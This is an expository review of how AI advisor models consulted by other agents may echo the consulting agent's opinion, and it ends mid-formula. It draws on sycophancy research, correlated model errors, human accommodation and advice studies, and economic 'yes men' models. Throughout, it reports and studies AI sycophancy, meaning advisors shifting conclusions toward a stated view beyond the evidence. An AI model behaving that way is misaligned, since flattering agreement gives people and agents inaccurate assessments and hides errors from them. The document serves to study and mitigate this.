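# Accommodation Pressure and the Independence of AI Advisors Consulted by Other Agents

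## How AI agents consult one another, and what independence means

AI agents that write software, search the web or analyse data often ask another AI model for help. They request a plan, a code review, a verdict on finished work or a second opinion on a diagnosis. The agent that asks, and then acts on the answer or ignores it, is the *consulting agent*. The model that answers is the *advisor*. The advisor usually reads the consulting agent's account of the problem, which tends to include that agent's own opinion. *Accommodation pressure* is the influence that this opinion, or the style in which it is expressed, has on the advisor's answer beyond what either warrants as evidence.

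A second opinion is worth having because it might differ from the first. If the advisor's answer shifts toward what the consulting agent already thought, the agent gets its own view back instead of an independent check. Some adaptation is still useful, because advice has to fit the problem and the agent that will use it.

### Models, agents and context windows

A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting numbers called parameters, which come to store a good deal of factual knowledge. *Parametric memory*, a short lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text.

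The other source of a model's answers is its context window, which holds all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic compares the window to working memory. The advisor's answer therefore depends on its parameters, the text in its window and some randomness in how it picks words. This makes advisors easier to study than people, because a researcher can ask a model a question, delete one sentence from the prompt and ask again, with the model having no memory of the first attempt.

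Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) break the loop into a thought, an action such as running a program, and an observation, which is whatever the program returns. Each round adds text to the context window. On a long task the window fills with early guesses and abandoned ideas, and many systems then replace the record with a summary. Zhu and colleagues warn that mistakes in such summaries are silent and that later reasoning builds on them. An early guess can therefore reach an advisor as an established fact.

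### Two arrangements

In one common arrangement, an *orchestrator* splits a task among *subagents*, each with its own context window. The text and context that one agent passes to another are called the *handoff*. Anthropic found that short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" worked poorly in its research system. One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The orchestrator now has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.

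Systems differ a lot in how much else they pass to a subagent. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, a subagent receives context only through a written brief. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project in which agents turn mathematics into computer-checkable form, the orchestrator can attach files and background notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false, but never its own conversation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes ordinary subagents, which start with a message the main agent writes plus standing project material, and "forks", which inherit the whole conversation.

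In the other arrangement, a cheaper model, the *executor*, carries out the task and consults a stronger model when it gets stuck. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) presents this as an inversion of the orchestrator pattern, and the company sells it as a ready-made tool. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) independently describes the same arrangement. Its advisor receives the task and the record of the work so far and returns a written assessment with recommended next steps, but takes no actions itself. On a test set of 50 software-repair tasks, the executor alone solved 18% and the stronger model alone solved 62%. The executor solved 48% when a trained controller decided when to consult the advisor.

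In 58% of the failures that remained in that experiment, the main fault was that the executor ignored the advisor's input. An advisor's independence is useful only if the consulting agent can act on a disagreement. Whether the agent can do so is a separate problem from whether the advisor will disagree at all.

The two arrangements expose the advisor to different amounts of the consulting agent's thinking. A subagent with a thin brief sees little of what the orchestrator suspects, but it may also have too little information to help. An advisor with the full record is well informed, but it has also read every step of the reasoning that led the executor to its current theory. Preventing the executor from asking a question does not remove this exposure. The advisor in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) cannot receive a specific question, leading or otherwise, but it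 still sees the executor's whole history, including its reasoning.

### An example: the crash and the cache

Suppose a coding agent maintains a web service that crashes about once an hour because it runs out of database connections. Early on, the agent read the code for the cache, which stores recently used data so that the service doesn't have to fetch it again, and saw that some entries were out of date. Since then it has believed that the cache causes the crashes. "Believed" here means that the claim is in the agent's context and guides what it does next.

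Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that a single agent tends to stop looking once it finds one plausible explanation, and that exploring one theory biases the investigation that follows. The source is a product manual that gives no measurements to support the warning, but anybody who has debugged software will recognise the problem.

The agent now writes to an advisor: "Stale entries pile up in the cache and bring the service down every hour. It started with last week's release. The cache log is attached. I'm certain it's the cache. What do you think is causing the crash?"

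In this message, the agent passes four things to the advisor: wording, such as "stale entries"; an assumption, which nobody has checked, that the trouble began with last week's release; selected evidence, since it attached the cache log but left out the database log; and its conclusion. The conclusion is the easiest to spot and remove. The assumption and the selection of evidence are harder, because an advisor may reject the cache theory and still search only last week's changes.

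### Telling adaptation from surrender

The *blind answer* is what the advisor says without seeing the consulting agent's view, and the *informed answer* is what it says after seeing it. For a fair comparison, everything else has to stay the same. Here the blind version of the message would keep the symptoms and the log but drop the claims about the cache. This would hide only the consulting agent's view. The choice of evidence can still steer the advisor's attention, as it does when the advisor receives nothing except the cache log. Each version also needs several runs, since a model can answer the same message differently each time.

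Suppose an advisor blames the database in both its blind and informed answers, but writes "expired records" in the first and "stale entries" in the second. This is *style convergence*, the movement of the advisor's wording, tone or syntax toward the consulting agent's. It helps here because the agent has been using "stale entries" in its own notes and can match the advice to them without guessing whether the advisor means the same thing. Some terms imply a theory of the cause, though, and an advisor that adopts the name "the cache crash" partly concedes that the cache is at fault.

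*View convergence* is any shift in the advisor's conclusion toward the consulting agent's, even a partial one. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) describes an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail and whose boss expects it to close. The employee tells the boss that things might not work out but there is still hope, which partly gives way to the boss's view without endorsing it. An advisor does the same if it writes that the database is the most likely cause, "although the cache may well play a role", and would not have added that clause if the consulting agent hadn't suspected the cache.

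Whether such a movement is a fault depends on what caused it. A *warranted update* is a change of answer justified by the evidence available at the time. Suppose the advisor has seen only the crash report and puts the probability that the cache is to blame at 30% and the database at 70%. The agent then sends its log file, which shows the cache filling up just before every crash. If that pattern is four times as likely when the cache is to blame as when the database is, the odds for the cache rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63%, and the advisor should change its answer to the cache.

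Now suppose the agent sends no log and writes only that it is certain. Its stated certainty is evidence only to the extent that it sounds more certain when it is right than when it is wrong. Language models do this unreliably; Sowietzki and colleagues cite earlier findings that their confidence is poorly calibrated. If the certain tone is 1.1 times as likely when the cache is at fault as when it isn't, the probability should rise from 30% to 32%. An advisor that raises it to 63% because of the tone has gone about 31 points too far. This excess is *sycophancy*, agreement with a stated view beyond what the evidence warrants.

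Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, put this contrast into two formal conditions. Write π for the model's distribution over answers, Q for the question, C for the evidence in the context, C′ for evidence that points the other way, and P for a display of authority or insistence, with ∅ for its absence:

- Pressure independence: π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q). With the evidence fixed, adding pressure changes nothing.
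- Evidence responsiveness: π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q). With the pressure fixed, reversing the evidence changes the answer.

A good advisor needs to meet both conditions. An advisor that always blames the database, whatever evidence it is shown, passes the test of pressure independence, but its advice is useless.

Evidence and pressure are harder to separate than the formulas imply. Mohsin and colleagues count it as pressure when someone says that the model should agree because the speaker is a doctor. Botas and colleagues count a doctor's diagnosis as new evidence, which a patient may rightly accept. The two judgements are compatible because a diagnosis, unlike a bare title, reports the results of an examination that the patient could not have carried out. A consulting agent's opinion may or may not rest on evidence of this kind. If the agent has run the program twenty times and noticed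 things that it left out of the message, its opinion deserves some weight as testimony. Deciding how much is hard, and an advisor that cannot ask what the opinion is based on has little information to decide with.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that one should judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. In the log file example, the advisor switches from blaming the database, which is the true cause, to blaming the cache. The update was still warranted, because credible evidence can sometimes support a wrong answer. A *harmful flip* occurs when a correct blind answer becomes wrong after the advisor sees the consulting agent's view, and a *helpful flip* occurs when a wrong blind answer becomes correct. Had the cache really been at fault, an advisor that gave in to the confident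 tone would have made a helpful flip for a bad reason, and over many cases such an advisor is only as accurate as the agents that consult it.

An accommodating advisor can give a wrong answer and also make the asker more confident in it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a person who shares a hypothesis with a chatbot, receives material chosen to fit it, and treats that material as independent evidence. This reasoning is circular, and even an unbiased person can fall into it. The coding agent makes the same mistake if it treats the advisor's agreement as a second diagnosis. It becomes more confident that the cache is at fault, even though nobody has checked the database.

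### Agreement without accommodation

Two models can also agree on a wrong answer without either having seen the other's. Perhaps both learned from thousands of programmers' posts in which a stale cache was the problem. The advisor's blind answer is then already "the cache", so hiding the agent's view would not have prevented the error. Only comparing blind and informed answers distinguishes this case from accommodation. Both can also occur together, as when a blind "possibly the cache" becomes an informed "certainly the cache".

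Errors of this sort are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

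Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same claims separately. They define *false agreement* as the case in which both models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

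FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance alone. If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, they will both accept 1% of false claims. That rises to 4.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 3.3% if the correlation is 0.26.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which are averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Mixing families lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing an advisor from a different company is therefore weak protection, at least for judging fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate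 more when one model judges text that the other wrote.

Shared training may not fully explain why models' errors are correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found error correlations of about 0.65 by its more robust measures. Similar training text would produce this pattern, but so would questions that mislead every model or mistakes in the answer key. An audit of the key suggested that its mistakes were not the main source, but the other two explanations remain open.

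Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) recommends using a fresh subagent to review code because it does not inherit the assumptions or blind spots of the main conversation. This is a good reason to get a blind answer, but it applies only to blind spots that arose in the conversation. A general-purpose subagent in Claude Code runs on the main conversation's model by default, so it shares any blind spots that come from training.

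### Where the evidence comes from

Few studies address accommodation pressure on AI advisors under that name. The closest literature is on sycophancy, and it mostly concerns models that defer to human users. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, found that more rounds of feedback and revision make models more sycophantic, and that false pressure lowered their accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Its conclusions are about human pressure on agents, so they leave open whether an advisor gives way to another agent as it would to a person. Shapira and colleagues provide a reason to expect some carry-over, because the models they tested also followed false claims attributed to sources other than the user.

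Research on debate and review among models, on delegation, and on correlated errors also covers parts of the subject. The oldest work comes from psychologists, who have long studied how speakers adapt to one another, notably in communication accommodation theory, and how people who give and take advice influence each other's judgement.

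## Human studies of accommodation, mimicry and advice

In the early 1970s the social psychologists Howard Giles, Donald Taylor and Richard Bourhis began to study why people change the way they speak when the listener changes. Their account covered only speech, but later researchers extended it to gesture, posture and written messages under the name *communication accommodation theory*. In *convergence* a speaker becomes more like the other person, and in *divergence* the speaker becomes less like them. Both are changes from how the speaker would otherwise talk, so two people who sound alike may have started out that way rather than converged.

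*Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) lists three explanations for convergence. People may converge to communicate more efficiently, as when a plumber and a customer settle on one name for a part. They may also do it to win the other person's approval, usually without noticing, or to maintain a positive social identity. This last motive can also produce divergence, since a speaker who wants to show they belong to a different group can keep or exaggerate an accent. Efficiency is the reason to want an advisor that adapts, but the desire for approval is the motive most likely to affect a speaker's conclusions as well as their wording.

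Speakers can also adjust more than the listener needs, which is called *overaccommodation*. Examples include using baby talk with every old person or shouting at somebody who is blind. The speaker usually means well but is relying on a stereotype, and the listener is served worse as a result. An AI advisor might do something similar if it read a terse, hurried message and cut the warnings from its answer to match.

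Listeners care why a speaker adapts. In 1979, Giles and Philip Smith described an experiment in which French Canadians heard an English Canadian switch to French. The listeners responded warmly when they attributed the switch to a wish to break down cultural barriers, and less warmly when they thought the situation had forced it.

### Function words and power

To measure style separately from agreement, researchers often count function words. These are the articles, pronouns, prepositions and other short words that hold a sentence together. They carry little of the content, and people choose them mostly without thinking.

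In *Linguistic Style Matching in Social Interaction*, Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) had pairs of students talk in private internet chat rooms, with 130 students in one experiment and 32 in another. They also analysed transcripts of President Nixon's conversations with three aides on the Watergate tapes. In all three sets, the partners' linguistic styles matched, both over whole conversations and from one turn to the next. The amount of matching was unrelated to how good the participants or outside judges thought the conversation was. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker concluded that matching reflects engagement rather than rapport, so two people in a fierce argument could match closely.

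Other work does connect matching with liking, but this connection is weak evidence about the quality of anyone's judgement. In *Linguistic indicators of social dynamics in small groups*, groups whose members matched more were more cohesive but did not give more correct answers on their task. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* points out that the similarity may have existed before the conversation began.

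Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, asked whether people echo those who have power over them. They used 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 exchanges from oral arguments before the US Supreme Court, where 311 lawyers and 11 Justices spoke across 204 cases. For a class of function words m, they define the coordination of speaker b toward speaker a as

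C^m(b, a) = P(b's reply contains m | a's message contains m) − P(b's reply contains m).

Suppose 30% of a lawyer's replies to a Justice contain a quantifier such as "few" or "much", but 36% do when the Justice has just used one. The lawyer's coordination on quantifiers is then 6 percentage points. Subtracting the overall rate accounts for how often the lawyer ordinarily uses quantifiers with that Justice. If the Justice used a quantifier in every remark, the measure would be zero whatever the lawyer did, because the two rates would be the same.

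The lawyers echoed the Justices significantly more than the Justices echoed the lawyers, and they echoed the Chief Justice more than they echoed the other Justices. On Wikipedia, editors coordinated more toward administrators, who have extra technical powers such as blocking other users. But administrators also coordinated toward others more than ordinary editors did, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

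The reason was partly who becomes an administrator. Wikipedia editors elect administrators in public, and the future winners already echoed others more than ordinary editors did before the election. After promotion, they echoed others less, while others echoed them more. Candidates who lost went on to echo others more. Because these comparisons follow the same people through a change of status, they are better evidence for an effect of power than comparisons between administrators and other editors.

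Speakers can also have less power because they need something from the listener. Lawyers have to win over hostile Justices more than friendly ones, and they coordinated their language more with Justices who went on to vote against their side. In Wikipedia's elections, voters likewise coordinated more with people who had voted the other way. These speakers converged in style while still arguing for their own view, so an AI advisor's use of the consulting agent's wording does not by itself show that the advisor has given in.

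Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2016), in *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon*, assigned roles at random because archives can't show how the same people would have behaved in other roles. In 144 five-minute conversations, each of twelve "workers" pitched business ideas to each of twelve "judges", who could raise the workers' pay. Another 16 people discussed ideas as equals. The workers converged toward their partner's style in 39% of conversations, the judges in 24% and the equals in 23% to 25%. Low power therefore seems to have raised convergence while high power had little effect, although even the workers diverged more often than they converged.

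The judges reported more rapport with workers who converged more, but those workers reported less rapport with the judges. Muir and colleagues suggest that some of the workers may have accommodated reluctantly because their pay depended on it. The role made a difference mainly to participants who scored high on traits such as Machiavellianism and self-monitoring, the habit of managing how one comes across. These findings come from only 24 people in the unequal roles, a small sample regardless of how many conversations they had.

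Status may matter much less when the lower-status person does not depend on the higher-status one. *Mark My Words!* covered 215,000 conversations between 2,200 pairs of Twitter users and found that people converged even in short messages that they did not have to answer at once. But a large following gives a person no particular power over whoever is replying, and the balance of influence within a pair had almost no relation to who had more followers.

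### Mimicry and the detection of lies

The best-known experiment on unconscious mimicry is in *The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999). Each student took turns describing photographs with one partner and then another, both secretly working for the researchers. One partner rubbed their face throughout and the other shook a foot. One smiled and the other did not. The analysis included 35 of the 39 students.

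The students smiled 1.03 times a minute with the smiling partner and 0.36 times with the other. They rubbed their faces more with the face-rubber (p < 0.025) and shook their feet more with the foot-shaker, though the second difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). They also copied the gestures of the unsmiling partner, which suggests that they would copy someone even without a reason to seek that person's approval. Chartrand and Bargh concluded that merely seeing a behaviour makes a person more likely to perform it. In another of their experiments, the partners copied some participants' posture and movements, and those participants liked their partners more.

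The evidence that strangers copy gestures is thinner than its fame suggests. The two people who coded the videos agreed only moderately on how often students rubbed their faces, with an average correlation of 0.50. Förster, Felser and Röseler, in *Replication of the Chameleon Effect*, repeated the experiment after publicly registering their plan, and describe the outcome as a partial success. FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt on record and reports that participants mimicked smiling but not foot shaking or face rubbing. Of the three behaviours, smiling is the easiest to explain without automatic copying, since people commonly smile back at somebody friendly.

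If mimicry helps people feel what another person is feeling, it might also make them easier to fool. Stel, van Dijk and Olivier (2009), in *You Want to Know the Truth?*, set up interactions in which one person lied or told the truth while the other either mimicked that person's face and movements or did not. Those who did not mimic judged both the speaker's truthfulness and the speaker's real emotions more accurately.

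Van Leusen (2012) ran 63 interrogations for a student thesis, *Leugendetectie*, and could not reproduce the result. The design combined two conditions for the person answering with three for the interrogator, leaving 10 or 11 interrogations in each cell. That is too few to detect anything but a large effect, so the failure lowers confidence in the original finding without refuting it. Observers behind a one-way mirror did detect deception better than the interrogators. People watching an exchange may be harder to mislead than those taking part, whether or not mimicry is the reason.

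There is little basis for applying these findings directly to software, because the mechanism proposed in people depends on facial expression and shared emotion, and a language model has no face. An equivalent in text would have to work through loaded wording, such as "the cache crash".

### Saying and believing

In 1978 E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes tested what happens when people adapt the content of a message to a listener, as well as its style. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* describes the classic procedure. A participant reads an ambiguous description of a person, such as someone who hates spending money and could be called either thrifty or stingy. The researcher mentions, as if in passing, that the listener likes or dislikes this person. The participant then describes the person to the listener and later tries to recall the original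 text.

Participants described a person more kindly to a listener who liked that person, which psychologists call *audience tuning*. They then remembered something closer to what they had said than to what they had read, which is known as the *saying-is-believing effect*.

Knowing the listener's attitude was not enough to change what people remembered. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) reports that the memory effect disappeared in the original study when participants expected to send a message but never produced it.

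Later experiments found that the relationship with the audience also matters. In *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!*, participants tuned their messages only for an audience they regarded as a desirable partner. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, in *Adjusting shared reality*, found no effect on memory when the audience belonged to another social group and participants learned only from the experimenter whether their message had worked. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, extended the procedure to audiences of several people. Participants tuned their messages when they saw the audience as a unit and trusted its knowledge.

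Trusting a listener's knowledge can justify some shift toward the listener's attitude, but wanting to get along with the listener cannot.

An AI advisor could show something like saying-is-believing because its context window includes what it has already written. If the consulting agent suspects the cache, for example, the advisor might open with a summary that gives the cache most of the space, and its diagnosis would then start from that slanted summary. This could happen without any wish to please the agent, and it would explain why an advisor might drift further toward the agent's view in a long answer than in a one-word verdict.

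### Answering to an audience

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that when people expect to have to justify a judgement to somebody, the effect on their thinking depends on whether they know what that person believes. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the research, describes one of his experiments from 1983. People who expected to answer to somebody with known liberal or conservative views shifted their stated positions toward that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who didn't know the person's views made no such shift. They thought about the issue in more complex ways and seemed to look for objections to their own position in advance, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism.

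In Tetlock's study based on a murder trial, accountability made people handle the evidence better if they learned of it before seeing the evidence, but not if they learned of it afterwards, presumably because they had already interpreted what they had read.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) added prior commitment as a factor. According to their model, people who have not yet taken a position shift toward the audience's view if they know it, because that takes the least effort, and think harder if they don't. People who have already committed themselves put their effort into defending what they said ("bolstering"). Commitment therefore protects people from conformity but can also make them slow to accept a good counterargument.

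People who knew their audience's views shifted their stated opinions toward them, though they may have privately thought something different. The difference hardly matters to a client, who receives only the stated opinion. A chapter from the US National Academies raises the same issue for intelligence analysts, who may have to answer to colleagues, whose views they may or may not know, before submitting their work. In economics, Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men" derives a similar result from the incentives of employees whose managers judge them against the managers' own opinions.

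### Advisors who know what the client wants

Professional advisors often learn the client's preferred answer before they begin. Bryan Cloyd and Brian Spilker (1999), in *The Influence of Client Preferences on Tax Professionals' Search for Judicial Precedents*, studied tax professionals whose client wanted a particular treatment of a transaction. The professionals focused their search on past court rulings that favoured the client, then overestimated the chance that a court would accept the client's position and recommended it too strongly.

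In that study, the bias arose in the search for evidence. An advisor in this position can be sincere, because the rulings in the file do support the recommendation. To expose the problem, the client would have to ask which rulings the advisor never looked for, rather than ask the advisor to justify the conclusion. AI advisors that can search a code base or the web face the same risk, and mentioning the cache in the request is enough to determine which files an advisor opens first.

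A client can influence an expert without stating a preference, because the client's identity can suggest which answer would be welcome. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores, although everyone used the same standard scoring instruments. Similarly, a consulting agent that deletes its conclusion but asks the advisor to "confirm that the patch is ready" has still revealed its view.

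Agreement of this kind also affects the person who receives the advice. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Ilan Yaniv, Shoham Choshen-Hillel and Maxim Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods and then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Some participants saw a random sample of opinions, while others saw opinions that the researchers had selected because they were close to the participant's first guess. The selected opinions left people more confident but less accurate. No advisor was trying to please anybody, so the harm came entirely from treating dependent opinions as independent.

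### Blind verification

Forensic laboratories face this problem because they routinely ask one examiner to check another's work. In 2004, after the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and an independent court-appointed expert confirmed the match, but Spanish police traced the print to another man.

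The US Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2006 and criticised a verification process in which the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. The review also found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, so a verifier who didn't know the first result might have made the same mistake, just as two AI models can share an error without either having seen the other's answer.

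Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) used the case in an experiment, reported in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*. Five experienced examiners each received a pair of prints that they had judged to be a match about five years earlier. They did not know this and were told that the pair was the one from the Mayfield error, which implied that the prints did not match. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original answer.

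The design is close to a comparison of blind and informed answers, because the same expert judges the same evidence with a different suggestion about the result. The result shows that expertise does not remove the influence of suggestion. But five people are too few to establish how common the effect is, and an infamous FBI mistake is a stronger suggestion than a colleague's ordinary opinion. Examiners' repeated judgements can also vary without any suggestion.

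Glenn Langenburg, Christophe Champod and Pat Wertheim (2009) reported more mixed results in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage of the ACE-V Methodology*. They gave experts and novices information that pointed toward a particular answer. The novices tended to follow it and make errors. The experts became more cautious, reaching fewer definite conclusions and making fewer errors than a control group. An informed answer can therefore differ from a blind one without moving toward the suggested view, and a test that records only agreement would not detect this.

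In *blind verification*, the laboratory gives the second examiner the evidence without the first examiner's result. This requires somebody to control what each examiner sees, and the second examiner may lack relevant context. In 2015, Dror and colleagues proposed a compromise called *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can later change the analysis within limits, but has to document any changes.

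A consulting agent could easily copy this order. It would send the symptoms and the logs, record the advisor's diagnosis, and only then reveal its own theory and ask whether anything should change. The agent would get an independent opinion and still let the advisor learn from what the agent knows. Tetlock's work on commitment suggests that the final step carries a risk, because an advisor that has just named the database as the cause might defend that answer against a good argument for the cache. Revealing the theory in a fresh conversation instead would avoid this, but would require a second call.

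### Predictions for AI advisors

People's motives for accommodation don't automatically apply to AI models. A model has no wages, no career and no colleagues it will meet again. But developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, this training can produce behaviour that resembles approval-seeking, whether or not the model wants approval. Models also learn from text in which people converge on one another's wording, so they could reproduce the habit without people's reasons for it.

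The table separates predictions that need something like a human motive from those that ordinary text processing could produce.

| Prediction | Human evidence | Does it need a motive? |
|---|---|---|
| An advisor moves more toward the consulting agent's view if it sees that view before committing to an answer. | Tetlock and colleagues on known audiences | Not necessarily. People took the easy route to acceptance, but a view in the prompt can steer a model's answer directly. |
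| An advisor that has committed to an answer resists the agent's view, including good arguments for it. | Tetlock and colleagues on bolstering | Not necessarily. People defend what they have said in public; a model may simply continue in line with its earlier text. |
| An advisor that tailors its summary to the agent's view also slants the diagnosis that follows. | Higgins and Rholes | No, as long as the summary stays in the context window. In people the effect depended on the relationship with the audience. |
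| An advisor with search tools looks mainly for evidence that supports the agent's theory. | Cloyd and Spilker | No. The words in the request can direct the search. |
| An advisor converges more toward an agent with a higher role, such as an orchestrator. | Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues; Muir and colleagues | Yes, or a learned substitute. The human effect appeared where people depended on the other person's decision. |
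| An advisor converges less toward an agent that it treats as an outsider. | *Adjusting shared reality* | Yes. Group identity has no obvious counterpart in a model, unless training has taught it to treat people and other AI models differently. |

The prediction about timing has the strongest support, since both the accountability experiments and the forensic cases are consistent with it and it holds under either explanation. The predictions about rank and group membership are much less certain. A researcher can test them by keeping the wording of a claim fixed and changing only its stated source, such as from an orchestrator to a subagent or from a person to another model. If the advisor changes its advice by the same amount each time, rank and group membership are not causing the change, and the text of the claim is the more likely cause.

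## Formal models of why advisors echo and what it costs

An employee can have good reason to agree with the boss even if neither of them is vain or timid. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of “Yes Men”*, traced this to how firms judge work they can't measure. Suppose a firm asks an employee to estimate the value of a project. It can't see how hard the employee works, and it won't learn the true value in time to base pay on it. It can compare the report only with the manager's own rougher estimate, so it pays the employee more when the two are close.

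This gives the employee a reason to work, because careful research brings the report nearer to the truth, and the manager's estimate should be somewhere near the truth too. An employee with no idea what the manager thinks can do no better than report an honest best guess, but that stops being true once the employee gets a hint of the manager's view.

A simplified numerical example shows why. The employee's research puts the project at $10 million, with an error variance of 1. The manager's estimate has an error variance of 2. The employee then overhears a remark suggesting that the manager's estimate is $6 million, but the remark is vague, which adds a variance of 1. As evidence about the project, the remark has a variance of 3, so an honest employee gives the research three times as much weight and reports $9 million. As evidence about the manager's opinion, the remark has a variance of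 1 and the research a variance of 3, so the remark gets three times as much weight and the report that pays best is $7 million.

If r, m and h are the variances of the research, the manager's estimate and the hint, then:

- Honest weight on the hint: r / (r + m + h)
- Best-paid weight on the hint: (r + m) / (r + m + h)

The difference is m / (r + m + h). It grows as the manager's estimate gets worse and the hint gets clearer, so reports are most distorted when a badly informed manager hints clearly at their estimate.

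A manager who understands all this can subtract their own estimate from the report, but not the employee's misreading of the hint. In the example, this leaves a signal about the project with an error variance of 10, compared with about 1.1 with honest reporting. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *“Yes Men,” Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

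The economist Robin Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* that the model implies a boss in this position should hide their opinion until the last possible moment, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their views known. Hanson suggests they do this because they have bosses of their own, who will think less of them if their subordinates disagree with them. A coding agent that needs a favourable review to finish its task is in a similar position, since stating its view to the reviewer makes approval more likely.

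Hiding an opinion also has a drawback, because the advisor may spend effort rediscovering what the asker already knows. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (De Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) models the tradeoff for a worker who gains only if the final estimate is close to the truth, so flattery is not rewarded. Telling the worker what the manager knows avoids the duplicated effort, but the worker may then do less research because it matters less to the outcome. This reduction is larger when the manager's information is more precise. An advisor that reads a detailed case for the cache might likewise investigate less, even if nothing in its training rewarded agreement.

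### From employees to trained models

Two parts of Prendergast's argument also apply to a model trained on people's ratings of its answers. The reward depends on the rater's opinion of the answer, at least where the rater can't check the facts, and the prompt often contains a hint about that opinion, because people asking for advice tend to mention what they think.

The part of Prendergast's model about effort doesn't carry over to AI advisors. The firm uses a poor measure of performance because it has to motivate a worker who would rather not work, whereas developers use ratings because many questions have no answer to check against. When developers can check the answer, as with code that can be tested automatically, they can reward correct answers directly and avoid the problem.

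The argument also requires the rater to share the view in the prompt. A rater who scores conversations that other people wrote may not share it, so the pull toward agreement should be weaker. A consulting agent normally rates nothing, so if an advisor echoes the agent, the likely cause is a tendency left over from training on people's ratings.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models a more persistent version of the problem. Unlike Prendergast's employee, who knows the difference between the truth and what the boss would like to hear, the learner in this model has no way to represent that difference and treats approval as a sign of accuracy. Agreeing brings approval, which the learner takes as evidence that agreeing was correct, so it agrees again. Depending on the reward scheme, the learner either settles into sycophancy or keeps switching in and out of it.

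If this is right, larger rewards for good answers won't necessarily help, because the learner misreads what the rewards are for. Xu and colleagues experimented on six families of models and found safe behaviour only within narrow ranges of reward. But the theory concerns learning from feedback, and most advisors don't learn between consultations. It is better read as an account of how training could produce an echoing advisor than of what happens during a consultation.

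### The cost on a yes-or-no question

Suppose the question has two possible answers. The consulting agent is right with probability p, the advisor's blind answer is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. With probability e, the advisor repeats the agent's view whatever its own answer would have been. Otherwise it gives its blind answer. Then:

- Advisor's accuracy = (1 − e)q + ep
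- Share of the agent's errors that the advisor catches = (1 − e)q
- Odds that the agent is right, given agreement = p / (1 − p) × [(1 − e)q + e] / [(1 − e)(1 − q) + e]
- Odds that the agent is right, given disagreement = p / (1 − p) × (1 − q) / q

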